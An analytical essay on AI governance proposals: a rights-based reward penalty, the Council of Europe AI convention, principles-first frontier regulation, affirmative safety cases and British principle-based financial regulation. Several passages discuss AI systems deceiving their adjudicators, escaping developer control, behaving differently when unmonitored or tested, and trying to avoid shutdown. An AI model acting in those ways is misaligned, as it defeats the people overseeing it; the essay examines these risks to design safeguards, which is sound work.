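Developers often train AI systems with numerical rewards. Bajgar and Horenovsky propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a plan risks violating somebody's rights, with a larger penalty for a death than for a lost finger. This penalty is a number inside the system, separate from any fine a court imposes on the company.

The penalty has to be large enough that success at the ordinary task can never make up for a serious risk to rights. The authors set it at

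penalty = R_max / p

where R_max is the most reward the system could ever earn from its task. Take R_max = 100 and p = 0.001. The penalty for a violation is then 100 / 0.001 = 100,000. A plan with a 0.5% chance of violating a right has an expected penalty of 0.005 × 100,000 = 500. Even perfect success earns only 100, so the system rejects the plan. A plan with a 0.01% chance has an expected penalty of 10, and the system may go ahead if the task is worth more than that and no better plan is available. A plan that earns the full 100 breaks even at a risk of exactly 0.1%, which is p.

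So p must be the chance of violation that people are willing to tolerate. The paper suggests otherwise, since it describes p by reference to a right that the system should "respect with probability at least p", which sounds like the chance of compliance. A designer who wanted 99.9% compliance and followed that wording would enter p = 0.999, and the penalty would shrink to about 100:

| Chance that the plan violates a right | Expected penalty if p = 0.001 | Expected penalty if p = 0.999 |
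|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.01 |

With p = 0.999, a plan with an even chance of killing someone would carry a penalty of 50 and a possible reward of 100, so the system would carry it out. A designer who prefers to work with the chance of compliance should divide by 1 − p instead. The error is easy to correct and doesn't undermine the idea, but a machine programmed with the sentence as written would be dangerous.

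The formula also needs R_max to be finite, because if the possible reward has no upper limit, a sufficiently good outcome will outweigh any penalty. The paper's example is an AI system whose owner wants as many happy descendants as possible. A designer could compress the scale, so that 100 descendants count as 90 points and 1,000 as 99, but this changes which gambles the system takes. The owner may prefer a 25% chance of 1,000 descendants to a 50% chance of 100, since the first averages 250 descendants and the second 50. On the compressed scale, the first gamble is worth about 25 points and the second 45, so the system chooses the one the owner likes less. The paper leaves this problem open.

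R_max must also cover everything the system could earn over its whole period of operation. Suppose a designer applied the formula to each decision separately, again with R_max = 100 and p = 0.001. A plan with a 0.05% risk would have an expected penalty of 50 and could pass. After 1,000 such decisions, the chance of at least one violation would be about 39%.

All of this depends on the system's own estimate of the risk. If a plan has a 1% chance of killing someone and the system puts it at 0.01%, the plan may well go ahead. The authors want well-calibrated estimates, ideally with formal guarantees, but these are hardest to provide in situations unlike anything in the training data, where much of the long-term risk lies. Somebody must also choose p, the tolerated risk. The authors say it should be extremely low but above zero, since a system that accepted no risk could do nothing. For comparison,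 they note that Americans tolerate about 13 road deaths a year per 100,000 registered vehicles, and they think advanced AI systems may be able to do far better.

### Disagreement between states

Governments that endorse the same right can disagree about what it forbids. Bajgar and Horenovsky reply that they would start only with rights that nearly every country already protects. They add that even authoritarian governments do not want dangerous AI systems violating rights on their streets without being instructed to. This is plausible for a robot that attacks people, but less convincing for surveillance or censorship, where the government may be the operator and have bought the system for that purpose. The proposal also excludes military and other security uses, so it would not cover some of the most dangerous systems.

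Where countries read a right differently, the authors suggest that an AI system could avoid anything that might count as a violation anywhere. This works as long as some course of action is acceptable everywhere. But suppose a man asks a search engine to hide reports of his old conviction. A court in one country may rule that leaving them up violates his privacy, while a court in another rules that removing them violates free speech, so neither choice is acceptable in both countries. The search engine could follow local law in each country, which the authors would allow, but then the convention would not set a common standard on this point.

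Negotiation may also weaken the protections before any system has to respect them. The paper calls this one of the more worrying risks and says only that avoiding it may take exceptional diplomatic effort. It also raises the opposite risk, that a strong court might start making policy, and proposes leaving some decisions to national bodies and building in checks and balances.

### Companies, and people not yet born

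Human rights law developed to protect people from their governments and mostly binds states. A company that trains AI models is not a party to any human rights treaty. Bajgar and Horenovsky answer that in some countries, mainly European ones, people can already rely on constitutional rights against private parties, and that extending this to AI is a natural step. They also point out that criminal law has protected life and property against everybody for centuries. This second argument is better, though it makes the proposal less distinctive. If criminal law already forbids an act, human rights mainly add a more general description of the aim, which could help in unforeseen cases that the criminal code does not cover.

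The framework is harder to apply to people who do not exist yet. Courts mostly decide cases that somebody brings, and a person who will be born in 2150 cannot bring one. A footnote in the proposal allows for including the rights of future generations once there is a consensus on them, as well as the rights of animals or digital minds. Until then, extinction would count as a violation of the right to life of everybody now alive, which is surely enough to forbid it. But a slower, irreversible loss of control might never come before a judge if no living person could show an injury. This is a good reason to have an agency that monitors AI systems and issues advisory opinions, since it could act without a claimant.

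The technical half of the proposal helps here because it builds a penalty into the AI system's own planning. This is meant to stop a plan before anyone is harmed, which matters since a fine is useless after an extinction. However, no court has ever ruled on a near-extinction, so the training data would contain no such cases and the model would have to extrapolate from ordinary killings and injuries. The paper acknowledges that its scheme gives only limited protection against harms that neither the AI system nor the adjudicators can foresee, such as the wider social effects of recommender systems.

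### Deceiving the judges

An AI system trained to do whatever the adjudicators would approve can also succeed by misleading them. It would still meet the definition of compliance if it hid the harmful part of a plan from a commission or persuaded the members that this part was harmless. Bajgar and Horenovsky call this one of the main open problems with their proposal and offer three partial answers.

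The commissions could use AI tools to forecast what a plan would lead to and to detect deception. This would help only if the commissions could trust the tools, and the proposal would limit them to tasks that people understand well. The commissions could also revise a verdict and increase the penalty years later, once the consequences were visible and their tools had improved. That might discourage deception by a system that will still be subject to penalties in ten years, but it would do nothing about one that has already escaped its developer's control, which is the case that people concerned with long-term risk fear most.

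The third answer adapts an idea that Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed for AI systems that only answer questions. The system describes a plan and predicts its consequences, and a random draw determines whether it carries out the plan. If it does, people compare the prediction with what happened. If it doesn't, a later, better-equipped commission, which the system has been unable to influence by acting, judges the plan from the description. A misleading description could still deceive that commission, although checking the plans that are carried out should make it riskier for the system to mislead.

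The authors point out that other approaches to AI safety face the same problem, so the problem is no reason to prefer them. This is fair, since any method that trains a system on human approval rewards it for winning approval. But judges have a harder job under this proposal than under most methods, because their verdicts define what counts as a violation. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will simply adapt to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Commissions with a few dozen members and a backlog of cases would be poorly placed to adapt.

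### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments have meanwhile negotiated a treaty on AI and human rights, and its terms show what they could agree on. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe (2024), a 46-state organisation that is separate from the EU and includes the European Court of Human Rights, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

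The convention requires states to uphold seven principles throughout the life of an AI system:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- transparency and oversight
- accountability and responsibility
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- reliability
- safe innovation

States must also ensure that risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are assessed and reduced, and must consider banning or suspending uses of AI that are incompatible with them. People whose rights an AI system has violated must have effective remedies, including enough information to contest a decision and a way to complain to an authority. These are partly positive duties, so the convention is broader than Bajgar and Horenovsky's list, but it does not mention loss of control over AI.

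The duties fall on states, and most are duties to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government may conclude that its existing laws are enough. The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty confirms this. It adds that the convention creates no new human rights and that its drafters deliberately kept the principles general so that states could apply them flexibly.

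This was partly a choice of form, which Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces to a 2020 feasibility study. The study gave three advantages of a framework convention over a more detailed treaty: it was too early for detailed obligations, states would be more willing to accept broad ones, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that the level of protection fell during the negotiations, as Bajgar and Horenovsky had feared. It is hard to say who was responsible, because the drafting group met in confidence. She does not think abstract obligations are necessarily weak, since states must read them together with existing human rights law.

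The main loss was full coverage of private companies. The convention applies in full only to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state must "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Under the explanatory report, those measures can be voluntary, so a government could meet a binding duty by encouraging companies to sign a pledge.

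The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly was not satisfied with the convention. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Assembly accepted that differences in legal and political tradition had led to abstract provisions, but urged member states to apply the convention fully to private companies when they ratified it. Norway declared on signing that it would, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the principles to companies through its AI Act, so in practice a company in the EU has to look to the Act for its duties.

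The convention also has three exemptions. It does not cover national defence. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the vague duty on companies and calls the security exemption "blanket". That word is a little too strong, since the text still requires security activities to respect international human rights law. But a state that relies on the exemption avoids the convention's own requirements on risk assessment and oversight.

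The research exemption matters more for long-term AI risk. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before selling access to it. It is unclear whether such a model is "available for use", or whether a test it might escape from counts as one that could interfere with human rights, though a court could reasonably answer yes to both.

The AI convention gives no court the job of interpreting it, whereas Bajgar and Horenovsky made a court's verdict the source of meaning. If two states disagree about what the convention means, they must negotiate or use another peaceful method of their choice. A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, can recommend interpretations, and each state must report to it within two years and set up independent oversight at home. The lack of a court may matter less in Europe, because the European Court of Human Rights often consults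 other treaties when it interprets its own. Stoyanova expects the AI convention's principles to influence human rights law in this way.

The convention is not yet in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States had signed, but China had not. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three of the 15 member states that have signed. The treaty will take effect about three months after this requirement is met.

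## A proposal to legislate principles first and rules later

Bajgar and Horenovsky would rely on judges to work out what a broad principle requires. Schuett and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, would let companies interpret the principle first and have a regulator check their interpretation. They wrote their proposal in 2024, when the most advanced models were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra.

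Legislators would begin by requiring frontier developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing the risks of their systems "to an acceptable level". Regulators and independent outsiders would closely monitor how each company did this. Governments would meanwhile hurry to hire and train people who can tell a good safety plan from a bad one. As companies and regulators learned which practices work, the law would become more specific.

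Regulators would supervise companies unusually closely. Companies would have to share information, and regulators could investigate them and correct practices that violated the principles. Before releasing a new system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a report that uses evidence to argue that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Outside bodies would test models for dangerous capabilities and check whether a company had followed its own safety policy. This oversight would apply only to frontier developers, because the authors think that most AI systems pose smaller and better-understood risks.

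### What precision costs

Legal scholars have argued for decades about how precise a law should be. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) uses the retirement of airline pilots as an example. Suppose an official wants pilots to stop flying once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. She could ban anyone from flying a commercial aircraft after their sixtieth birthday. She could ban anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". Or she could publish tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors into a score, and disqualify pilots with certain scores.

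Diver judges such wordings by three qualities. A transparent wording means the same thing to everybody, an accessible one is easy to apply, and a congruent one produces the results its author wanted. The age limit is transparent and accessible, but it grounds many fit pilots and may let some unfit ones fly. "Unreasonable risk" seems to match the official's aim, but two doctors could disagree about the same pilot. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they take a lot of work to apply. Adding exceptions leaves the official with the same choice, because if she exempts healthy sixty-year-olds, she has to decide how to define "healthy".

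Like the age limit, a threshold based on training computation is easy for an official to apply, but it catches some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. "AI systems should be safe and secure" is closer to "unreasonable risk". Diver suggests measuring a wording's transparency by giving people hypothetical cases and counting how often they agree. The White House commitments did rather poorly on a similar test, in which the two scorers disagreed early on.

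Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains that rules usually cost lawmakers more to write, while standards (the lawyers' word for principles of this kind) later cost more for the people who interpret and apply them. People are also more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply beforehand what it requires. Under a standard, they may learn this only when a court or agency judges what they have already done.

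Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule on testing AI models costs $5 million to write and $100,000 to apply to each model, while a principle costs $500,000 to write and $1 million to apply to each model. With five models, both cost $5.5 million in total, and with more than five the rule is cheaper. But if the technology changes so quickly that officials must write the rule twice, the principle remains cheaper for up to ten models. So principles make most sense while there are few frontier developers and their methods change quickly, and less sense once dozens of companies are training such models. The calculation leaves out that a company knows its own costs better than the regulator does. Under a principle, it has a reason to exaggerate how expensive a safeguard would be.

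Schuett and colleagues compare the two approaches in more detail. These are the main differences they find:

| | Rules | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Legal certainty | Companies can tell beforehand what the law allows | Companies are less sure, and regulators may act arbitrarily |
| Cost of enforcement | Usually lower, because inspectors compare conduct with a text | Usually higher, because regulators judge case by case |
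| Adaptability | Lawmakers must update them often | They last longer |
| Box-ticking | Companies may follow the wording and exploit loopholes | Companies may do too much or too little, depending on how much risk they accept |
| Discretion | Regulators have little | Regulators have a lot, and can treat companies differently according to their record |
| New safety methods | Companies gain little by inventing them | Companies can adopt whatever works best |
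| Responsibility for the content | Lawmakers | Partly companies, which can leave gaps |

Their example of gaming a rule is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. They also think that principles, unlike rules, usually cover the right cases. Diver gives a reason to doubt this, since a principle fits its purpose only if the people applying it understand its words as the lawmaker did. If a company takes "acceptable risk" to mean risk that its investors accept, the principle will fail in its purpose as badly as a poor rule would.

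Lawmakers can also make rules more flexible. Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, suggests allowing officials and citizens to make legitimate revisions where a rule is too rigid. For AI, a regulator might require a particular test but let a developer use a better one if the developer published its reasons and the regulator agreed. This would preserve some certainty, although the regulator would still need people who could tell whether the new test was better.

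### How specific, and written by whom

A law can contain both principles and rules, so Schuett and colleagues ask how specific each requirement should be. They consider three levels, each more specific than the last: legislation, agency regulations, and voluntary standards. Voluntary standards can still have legal effects. In the EU, regulators presume that a company following certain official standards complies with the law.

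Four questions set the upper limit on how specific a requirement should be:

1. How well do people understand the risk?
2. Do they know what conduct would reduce it?
3. How important is legal certainty?
4. Do the companies' incentives match the aim of the law?

If experts cannot describe how the harm would happen, or disagree about what would prevent it, a precise rule is likely to be ineffective or needlessly burdensome. Precise rules make more sense when there is a strong need for certainty, or when companies' incentives are poorly aligned and regulators cannot closely monitor how they apply a principle.

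The next four questions help decide who should supply the detail:

1. Who has the expertise and information?
2. How often will the requirement need updating, and who can update it quickly?
3. Whose incentives match the aim of the law?
4. Can the body that delegates the work oversee the body that does it?

A legislature might leave the detail to a standards committee because the committee's members understand the technology. If most of them work for the companies concerned, the legislature may prefer to give the job to a regulator, or at least keep the power to reject the committee's standard. The framework has no formula for weighing conflicting answers. Its authors call it a coarse tool and are quite unsure about many of their results.

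They apply it to nine safety practices that the British government published before the Bletchley summit. One is testing models for dangerous capabilities. The most abstract version of this duty would require "adequate" testing methods. A middle version would mention evaluations and red teaming, list the kinds of capability to look for, involve independent testers and require companies to use the results when deciding whether to release a model. The most specific version would prescribe the whole testing procedure.

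The authors prefer fairly abstract wording on testing, even in voluntary standards, because the science was new in 2024 and had no settled best practices. The hardest part is elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. A model may fail a hacking task when a tester simply asks it, but succeed with better instructions, software tools or some extra training. If a rule required one method, the results could soon be falsely reassuring. Companies also employ many of the best specialists and know which techniques work on their own models.

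This seems to give too little weight to incentives, which are among the framework's own questions. A company that puts little effort into elicitation will find fewer dangerous capabilities and can release its model sooner. The middle version would help if the independent testers had enough time and access to do their own elicitation.

A thief who copied a model's weights would get its abilities for a fraction of what it cost to train, and could bypass its safeguards. Lawmakers can draw on established cybersecurity practices, including guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and from NIST, the US standards agency. Attacks specific to AI are less well understood, but specialists had already written fairly prescriptive guidelines on them by 2024. The authors therefore put the requirement to protect model weights near the middle of the scale.

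The proposal would let regulators and standards bodies supply much of the detail, with help from national security agencies. Many companies don't know how foreign states steal secrets, but these agencies do, sometimes from classified sources. A regulator might, for example, require two people to approve any copying of a model's weights but let the company choose the software. Such a rule would be useful because most signatories of the White House commitments showed no public evidence of protecting their weights.

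The other seven practices end up at various points on the scale:

| Practice | How specific for now | Who supplies the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities | Abstract, but legislation could be at least as specific as the Seoul commitments | Companies, with regulators overseeing them |
| Reporting to governments and the public | Quite specific | Mainly regulators |
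| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Fairly specific for ordinary software faults, less so for faults in AI models | Regulators for the first kind, with more left to standards bodies and companies for the second |
| Labels on AI-generated material | Rather specific where existing standards fit, more abstract for AI agents | Standards bodies, drawing on companies' expertise |
| Research on AI risks | Abstract, though access for outside researchers could be more specific | Government institutes may outline the topics; researchers choose the methods |
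| Preventing misuse | Abstract | Standards bodies set goals, such as resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards; companies choose the methods |
| Checks on training data | Abstract | Mostly companies, though standards bodies can recommend methods |

The proposal is less permissive than "principles first" suggests, because lawmakers could already write fairly specific requirements on reporting and on parts of security, vulnerability reporting and labelling.

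### Seven assumptions

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice, which later events have tested to different degrees:

- A: People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly. This still looks right. The authors cited assessments from 2023 and 2024 that existing models did not meaningfully increase the risk of biological attacks. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make such weapons.
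- B: Many safety practices are new. This was still true of safety frameworks in 2025, by Chris Meserole's account.
- C: Developers are best placed to improve those practices. Anthropic relied on a similar claim in February 2026, when it defended dropping its promise to pause. But the authors themselves credit METR, a nonprofit, with first developing the kind of scaling policy that Anthropic adopted.
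- D: Developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Anthropic's change of course supports this, since the company justified it by pointing to its rivals.
- E: Regulators have limited expertise and information. The US government lost a source of information in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that the authors had expected to produce detailed reporting requirements. State laws have since filled part of the gap.
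- F: Regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules. There is little public evidence on how well they judge safety frameworks. The EU's 2025 code of practice suggests that experts appointed by a regulator can write fairly detailed provisions.
- G: Developers can cope with legal uncertainty. Google and OpenAI surely can, but it is less clear for smaller developers such as Mistral.

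The paper concludes that if any of these assumptions is wrong, a more rule-based approach might be better. This is right for most of them. If people understood the risks and knew which safeguards worked, contrary to A and B, lawmakers could write rules with less danger of getting them wrong. If universities could improve safety practices as well as companies can, contrary to C, there would be less reason to leave companies so much freedom. If regulators were well informed, they could write more of the rules themselves, and if there were many small developers, those developers would need to know exactly what the law required.

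D's failure, by contrast, would favour principles, because it would be safer to trust companies with broad principles if they wanted the same things as the public. The authors are unsure what the existing conflict of interest implies, because companies might abuse the freedom that a principle gives them but might also look for loopholes in a rule.

The proposal depends most heavily on regulators being able to tell whether a company's safety plan is adequate. If they cannot, a broad principle gives the public little protection. That would be a reason to prefer rules that almost anyone could check, such as a limit on the computation used to train a model, one of the paper's examples of a rule-based approach. Such a limit would be crude and would probably block some harmless models, but officials could enforce it without understanding a model's behaviour.

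### Who keeps the companies honest?

The most obvious objection is that companies would write the first version of their own duties. The proposal relies on close supervision to prevent abuse, with regulators able to reject inadequate practices and third parties checking companies' claims. This helps, but the regulator still starts from the companies' drafts. If every leading developer tests for the same four dangers, a regulator worried about a fifth has to explain why the whole industry's practice is inadequate, whereas under a rule the companies would have to explain why they should not test for it.

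Regulators may also lack the staff to do this. The authors point out that AI companies can offer researchers unrestricted access to models and much higher salaries than other research institutions can. They conclude that companies will develop the best safety practices, but this is also a reason to expect governments to struggle to hire people who can judge those practices. They respond that judging a practice is much easier than designing one, and that regulators can consult independent experts until they have enough of their own.

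This is partly true, since an examiner can often find a mistake in a proof she could not have written. But a safety case also depends on experiments, and an examiner might find the argument convincing without knowing that the company had left out the experiment most likely to undermine it. Officials who worked in the company's offices would be more likely to learn of the omission. But they might also come to see things as the company does, a kind of industry capture that the authors warn about.

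The move from principles to rules may never happen. The proposal doesn't set a date for it, define a test for when a practice is ready to become a rule, or require any institution to decide. Under the proposal, rules would follow as best practices emerge and regulators gain expertise, but AI may keep changing too quickly for best practices to settle. Companies that have built their compliance departments around their own policies may also resist replacing those policies.

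The paper's main historical example, US nuclear regulation, moved in the opposite direction. Regulators began with detailed rules, which failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and which critics also considered too burdensome. From the 1990s the regulators moved towards principles. The paper notes that nuclear power differed from AI in an important way, because the US military developed the technology first and so the regulators initially knew more than the industry. That helps explain why AI regulation might start with principles, but it isn't evidence that AI regulation would later move to rules.

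A legislature could make the move from principles to rules more likely by writing it into the law. For example, it could require the regulator to publish a report every two years listing the principles it is ready to turn into rules and explaining what is delaying the others. It could also begin with the requirements that the proposal already treats as specific enough for rules, such as reporting.

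The proposal also leaves open what would happen to a company that broke a principle. It lists fines, liability for harm, withdrawal of a system from the market, licences and compulsory insurance, and predicts that regulators will need some combination. But punishing a company for taking an "unacceptable" risk seems unfair if it had no way of knowing what the regulator would accept. British financial regulators have dealt with this problem for years, partly by using guidance and supervision to tell firms what a principle means.

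### Affirmative safety

A law that requires acceptable risk also has to deal with cases where nobody knows how large the risk is. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Affirmative safety* that the developer should not go ahead in such cases. They want companies to prove that a high-risk system is safe enough before developing or deploying it. In the pilot example, this would mean grounding every pilot who had not yet proved they were fit to fly.

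Under their approach, the regulator would list the main risks and set a maximum probability for each, and the developer would have to present evidence that its activities stayed below those limits. They suggest a limit of 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control, major risks from AI-enabled biological weapons, and cyber capabilities that threaten national security. They suggest 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock caused by automation. These numbers are illustrative, but other dangerous industries already use this method. For example, the designer of a US nuclear reactor must show that core damage would be expected less than once in 10,000 years.

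Schuett and colleagues also suggest safety cases. The main difference is that Wasil and colleagues would replace "an acceptable level" with a number and treat missing evidence as a reason to stop. This combines a rule with a principle, because the regulator sets the limit but the developer chooses how to show that it has met it. Wasil and colleagues contrast their approach with NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which sets no limits on risk. If a system poses catastrophic risks, NIST does advise developers to stop until they can manage them, but companies are free to ignore this advice.

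Developers could present several kinds of evidence. One is behavioral. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice helps train a model on a task, and an expert then checks whether the model learned the task or only learned to give wrong answers that the novice would believe. Another kind comes from examining a model's internal workings. Testers could give a developer 100 models that behave identically in the cases shown, some of which would disobey when they detected no monitoring. The developer would have to identify the disobedient ones from their internals. A third kind would come from building systems with mathematical guarantees of safety from the start.

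A safety case could also cover how the company is run. Inspectors might interview staff and review past decisions, as international teams do when they assess the safety culture of nuclear plants. The company might also have to show that it protects its model weights and has an emergency plan, perhaps including a way for the government to halt a dangerous experiment.

The suggested numerical limits are hard to apply because they do not specify whether they cover each model, each company or each year. If each new model may carry a 1 in 100,000 risk of widespread loss of control, and companies release 50 such models a year for 20 years, the total risk is about 1%. If the limit instead covers the whole industry over those 20 years, the permitted total risk is about a thousand times smaller.

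Proving such a small risk is harder still. A developer would need about 300,000 independent tests without a failure to show, by testing alone and with 95% confidence, that failures happen less than once in 100,000 attempts. The tests would also have to resemble real use. Wasil and colleagues note that models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. They also acknowledge that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case. In 2024, then, no developer could have shown that its most advanced model met a limit of 1 in 100,000 for loss of control.

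A regulator that enforced such limits strictly would have to stop frontier development until the science improved. Some people who worry about long-term AI risk would welcome that, but a government that did not want to stop development would be tempted to accept weak evidence. The precise number would then work much like the vague principle it replaced, though the public might mistake it for a measurement.

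The burden of proof could be useful even without a number. Wasil and colleagues refer to the physicist Richard Feynman's comments on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Feynman saw this as a warning that the equipment was not working as its designers expected, and thought the earlier flights did not guarantee that later ones would be safe. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to AI. If a model tried to avoid being shut down during a test but caused no harm, the developer would have to explain why the model had done so before releasing it.

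## British financial regulation: how managers learn what a principle requires

British financial firms have had to obey very general principles since 1992, so there is a long record of how managers find out what such principles require. Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, has studied much of that record. In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, Black (2008) recounts that the regulator at the time issued ten principles in 1992, mainly to establish its authority over the industry's self-regulatory bodies. Its successor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had eleven, called the Principles for Businesses. One requires a firm to act with integrity, and the sixth requires it to take proper account of its customers' interests and "treat them fairly".

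The Principles are legally binding. The FSA could censure or fine a firm for breaking one, or ask a court to make the firm repay its gains, but it had to show that the firm was at fault. The FSA had used a power in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 to stop customers from suing over a breach. In *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority & Anor*, the High Court judge Ouseley (2011) accepted the FSA's explanation that it wanted to control how the Principles developed instead of leaving this to private lawsuits.

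The FSA also had several thousand pages of detailed rules and guidance, and used the Principles where these did not cover a case. In 2005 it fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up almost £10 million in profits over a strategy devised by five of its London traders. They had sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. No detailed rule forbade this, since their writers had not foreseen it, so the FSA relied on two Principles about care and risk management.

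When the FSA was new, its leaders assured firms that it would not punish them for breaching a Principle alone. By 2007/08, 44% of its enforcement actions relied solely on Principles, up from 30% a year earlier, according to Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*.

### Treating customers fairly

The duty to treat customers fairly shows how a few words can turn into a large amount of work. By 2004 the FSA was telling senior managers to think for themselves about what fairness required, and not to wait for more detailed rules. It later set out six outcomes that firms had to achieve:

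- Fair treatment is central to the firm's culture.
- The firm designs products for particular groups of customers and markets them accordingly.
- It gives customers clear information before, during and after a sale.
- Its advice suits the customer's circumstances.
- Its products and service match what it led customers to expect.
- Customers can switch, claim or complain without unreasonable obstacles.

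Firms had to produce internal figures and reports showing that they achieved these outcomes at every stage, from designing a product and setting sales commissions to handling complaints. They also had to send mystery shoppers to test their sales teams. If a bank's figures showed that staff on commission sold an insurance policy to nine borrowers in ten, a sales director who had been proud of that number might now have to explain to a supervisor at the regulator why so many borrowers needed the policy.

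Some firms wanted to use customer satisfaction surveys as evidence that they had sold suitable products. The FSA replied that financial products are hard to understand, so a customer could be satisfied with an unsuitable one. It also published reviews with examples of good and poor practice. Because the FSA could examine many firms, it could show each firm how it compared with the rest.

The FSA sometimes penalised managers personally for poor selling. In May 2008 it fined the chief executive of a publicly quoted company for the first time. Paul Briant of Land of Leather, a furniture retailer, had allowed untrained staff to sell insurance on customers' loans. He had to pay £14,000 and the company £210,000.

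### Regulatory conversations

People had to propose, argue about and eventually accept the reading that "fairly" required a firm to use mystery shoppers, because nobody could have worked that out from the word itself. In *Regulatory Conversations*, Black (2002) uses the title phrase for the exchanges between everyone involved in regulation. When regulators apply a principle, these conversations are repeated, reasoned discussions of its purpose and what it requires in a particular situation.

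Suppose a bank's compliance officer wants to know whether a leaflet is enough to explain an insurance policy's exclusions. She asks the bank's supervisor at the FSA, who has seen how other banks do it and says that customers rarely read leaflets. The officer rewrites the training manual so that sales staff explain the exclusions aloud. The bank's law firm mentions the change to its other clients, and a trade association adds it to its guidance. Eventually most people in the industry would answer the question the same way, although the principle has not changed. Black calls a group that shares a reading like this an interpretive community.

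On this account, a principle becomes certain when the people who apply it understand it the same way. Regulatory conversations can therefore improve how a principle does on Diver's test, in which people apply its wording to hypothetical cases, even if the text stays the same.

Newcomers may not know what everyone else has agreed. The rules of the London Stock Exchange's junior market did not specify what percentage of a company's shares had to be available to the public, but advisers who worked there regularly knew that the exchange expected at least 10%. When more outsiders arrived, the exchange had to write down some of its unwritten expectations, and it restated its rules in 2007.

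The FSA made some of these exchanges more formal. It could "confirm" a trade association's guidance. A firm that had followed confirmed guidance could cite it in its defence, but the FSA would not treat a departure from the guidance as a breach. On money laundering, the FSA cut its own rules to two pages and relied on guidance from an industry group.

Consultants and legal advisers often take part in these conversations, but Black notes that consumers rarely do. Similarly, if only officials and developers attended a policy dialogue on AI, they might well agree on an interpretation of "acceptable risk" that the people exposed to the risk would reject.

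*Regulatory Interpretation* (2010) contrasts this conversational view with a "constructive" one based on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. On the conversational view, a manager interprets a principle much as she would a remark, by trying to understand what the regulator means. Dworkin thought that an interpreter should look for the reading that best serves the purpose and values behind a practice, so the regulator can be wrong. The difference could matter if an AI developer knew of a danger that its regulator had not yet noticed. A manager who asked only what the regulator expected might conclude that she had done enough, even if the principle's purpose required more.

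### Why flexible principles can make firms cautious

Black describes seven paradoxes of principle-based regulation, ways in which principles can undermine the benefits they are supposed to bring. One is that principles leave firms free to choose how to comply, but a firm that cannot predict what the regulator will accept may choose the safest method or copy its competitors. The fairness programme created a lot of work for consultants, and there were anecdotes of an "arms race" in which financial institutions bought ever more expensive compliance systems. These systems were fundamentally similar, though they differed in detail.

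Two other paradoxes are about language. Supervisors can come to give a general phrase a precise meaning, because a rule of thumb saves them from thinking each case through, but firms may not know that meaning. A principle is also usually written in plain words, but the explanations of it can be overwhelming. The FSA explained fairness in so many speeches and papers that compliance staff and lawyers searched each new one for hints of a change. Lawyers also found its reasoning unfamiliar. They learn settled methods for interpreting a text, whereas regulators argue from purposes and consequences, and may take a case partly to make an example of someone. Black repeats a common remark that managers like principles while lawyers and compliance staff do not.

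If the regulator never punishes a breach, firms will stop taking the principle seriously, but if it punishes every mistake, they will demand detailed rules to protect themselves. A principle gives a reluctant firm more to argue about than a detailed rule does. An inspector can measure a fire door, but she and the firm may disagree at length about what a "safe system of work" requires, and a regulator without political support may give up.

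Inside a firm, principles give the compliance department more to decide. This can strengthen a department that managers already respect but overwhelm a weak one. Principles can also make a firm's culture less ethical, although they are meant to do the opposite. The firm has to judge what fairness requires and could be wrong, so it starts to manage that risk. It may then compare the cost of complying with the likely penalty and treat breaking the principle as an option. An AI developer could similarly shift from asking how much danger is acceptable to asking how much the regulator is likely to detect.

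The last paradox is that principles can build trust between firms and regulators but work only if some trust already exists. Black adds that detailed rules do not necessarily avoid these problems, and that research on compliance departments gives little reason to think the form of the rules determines whether a department is effective.

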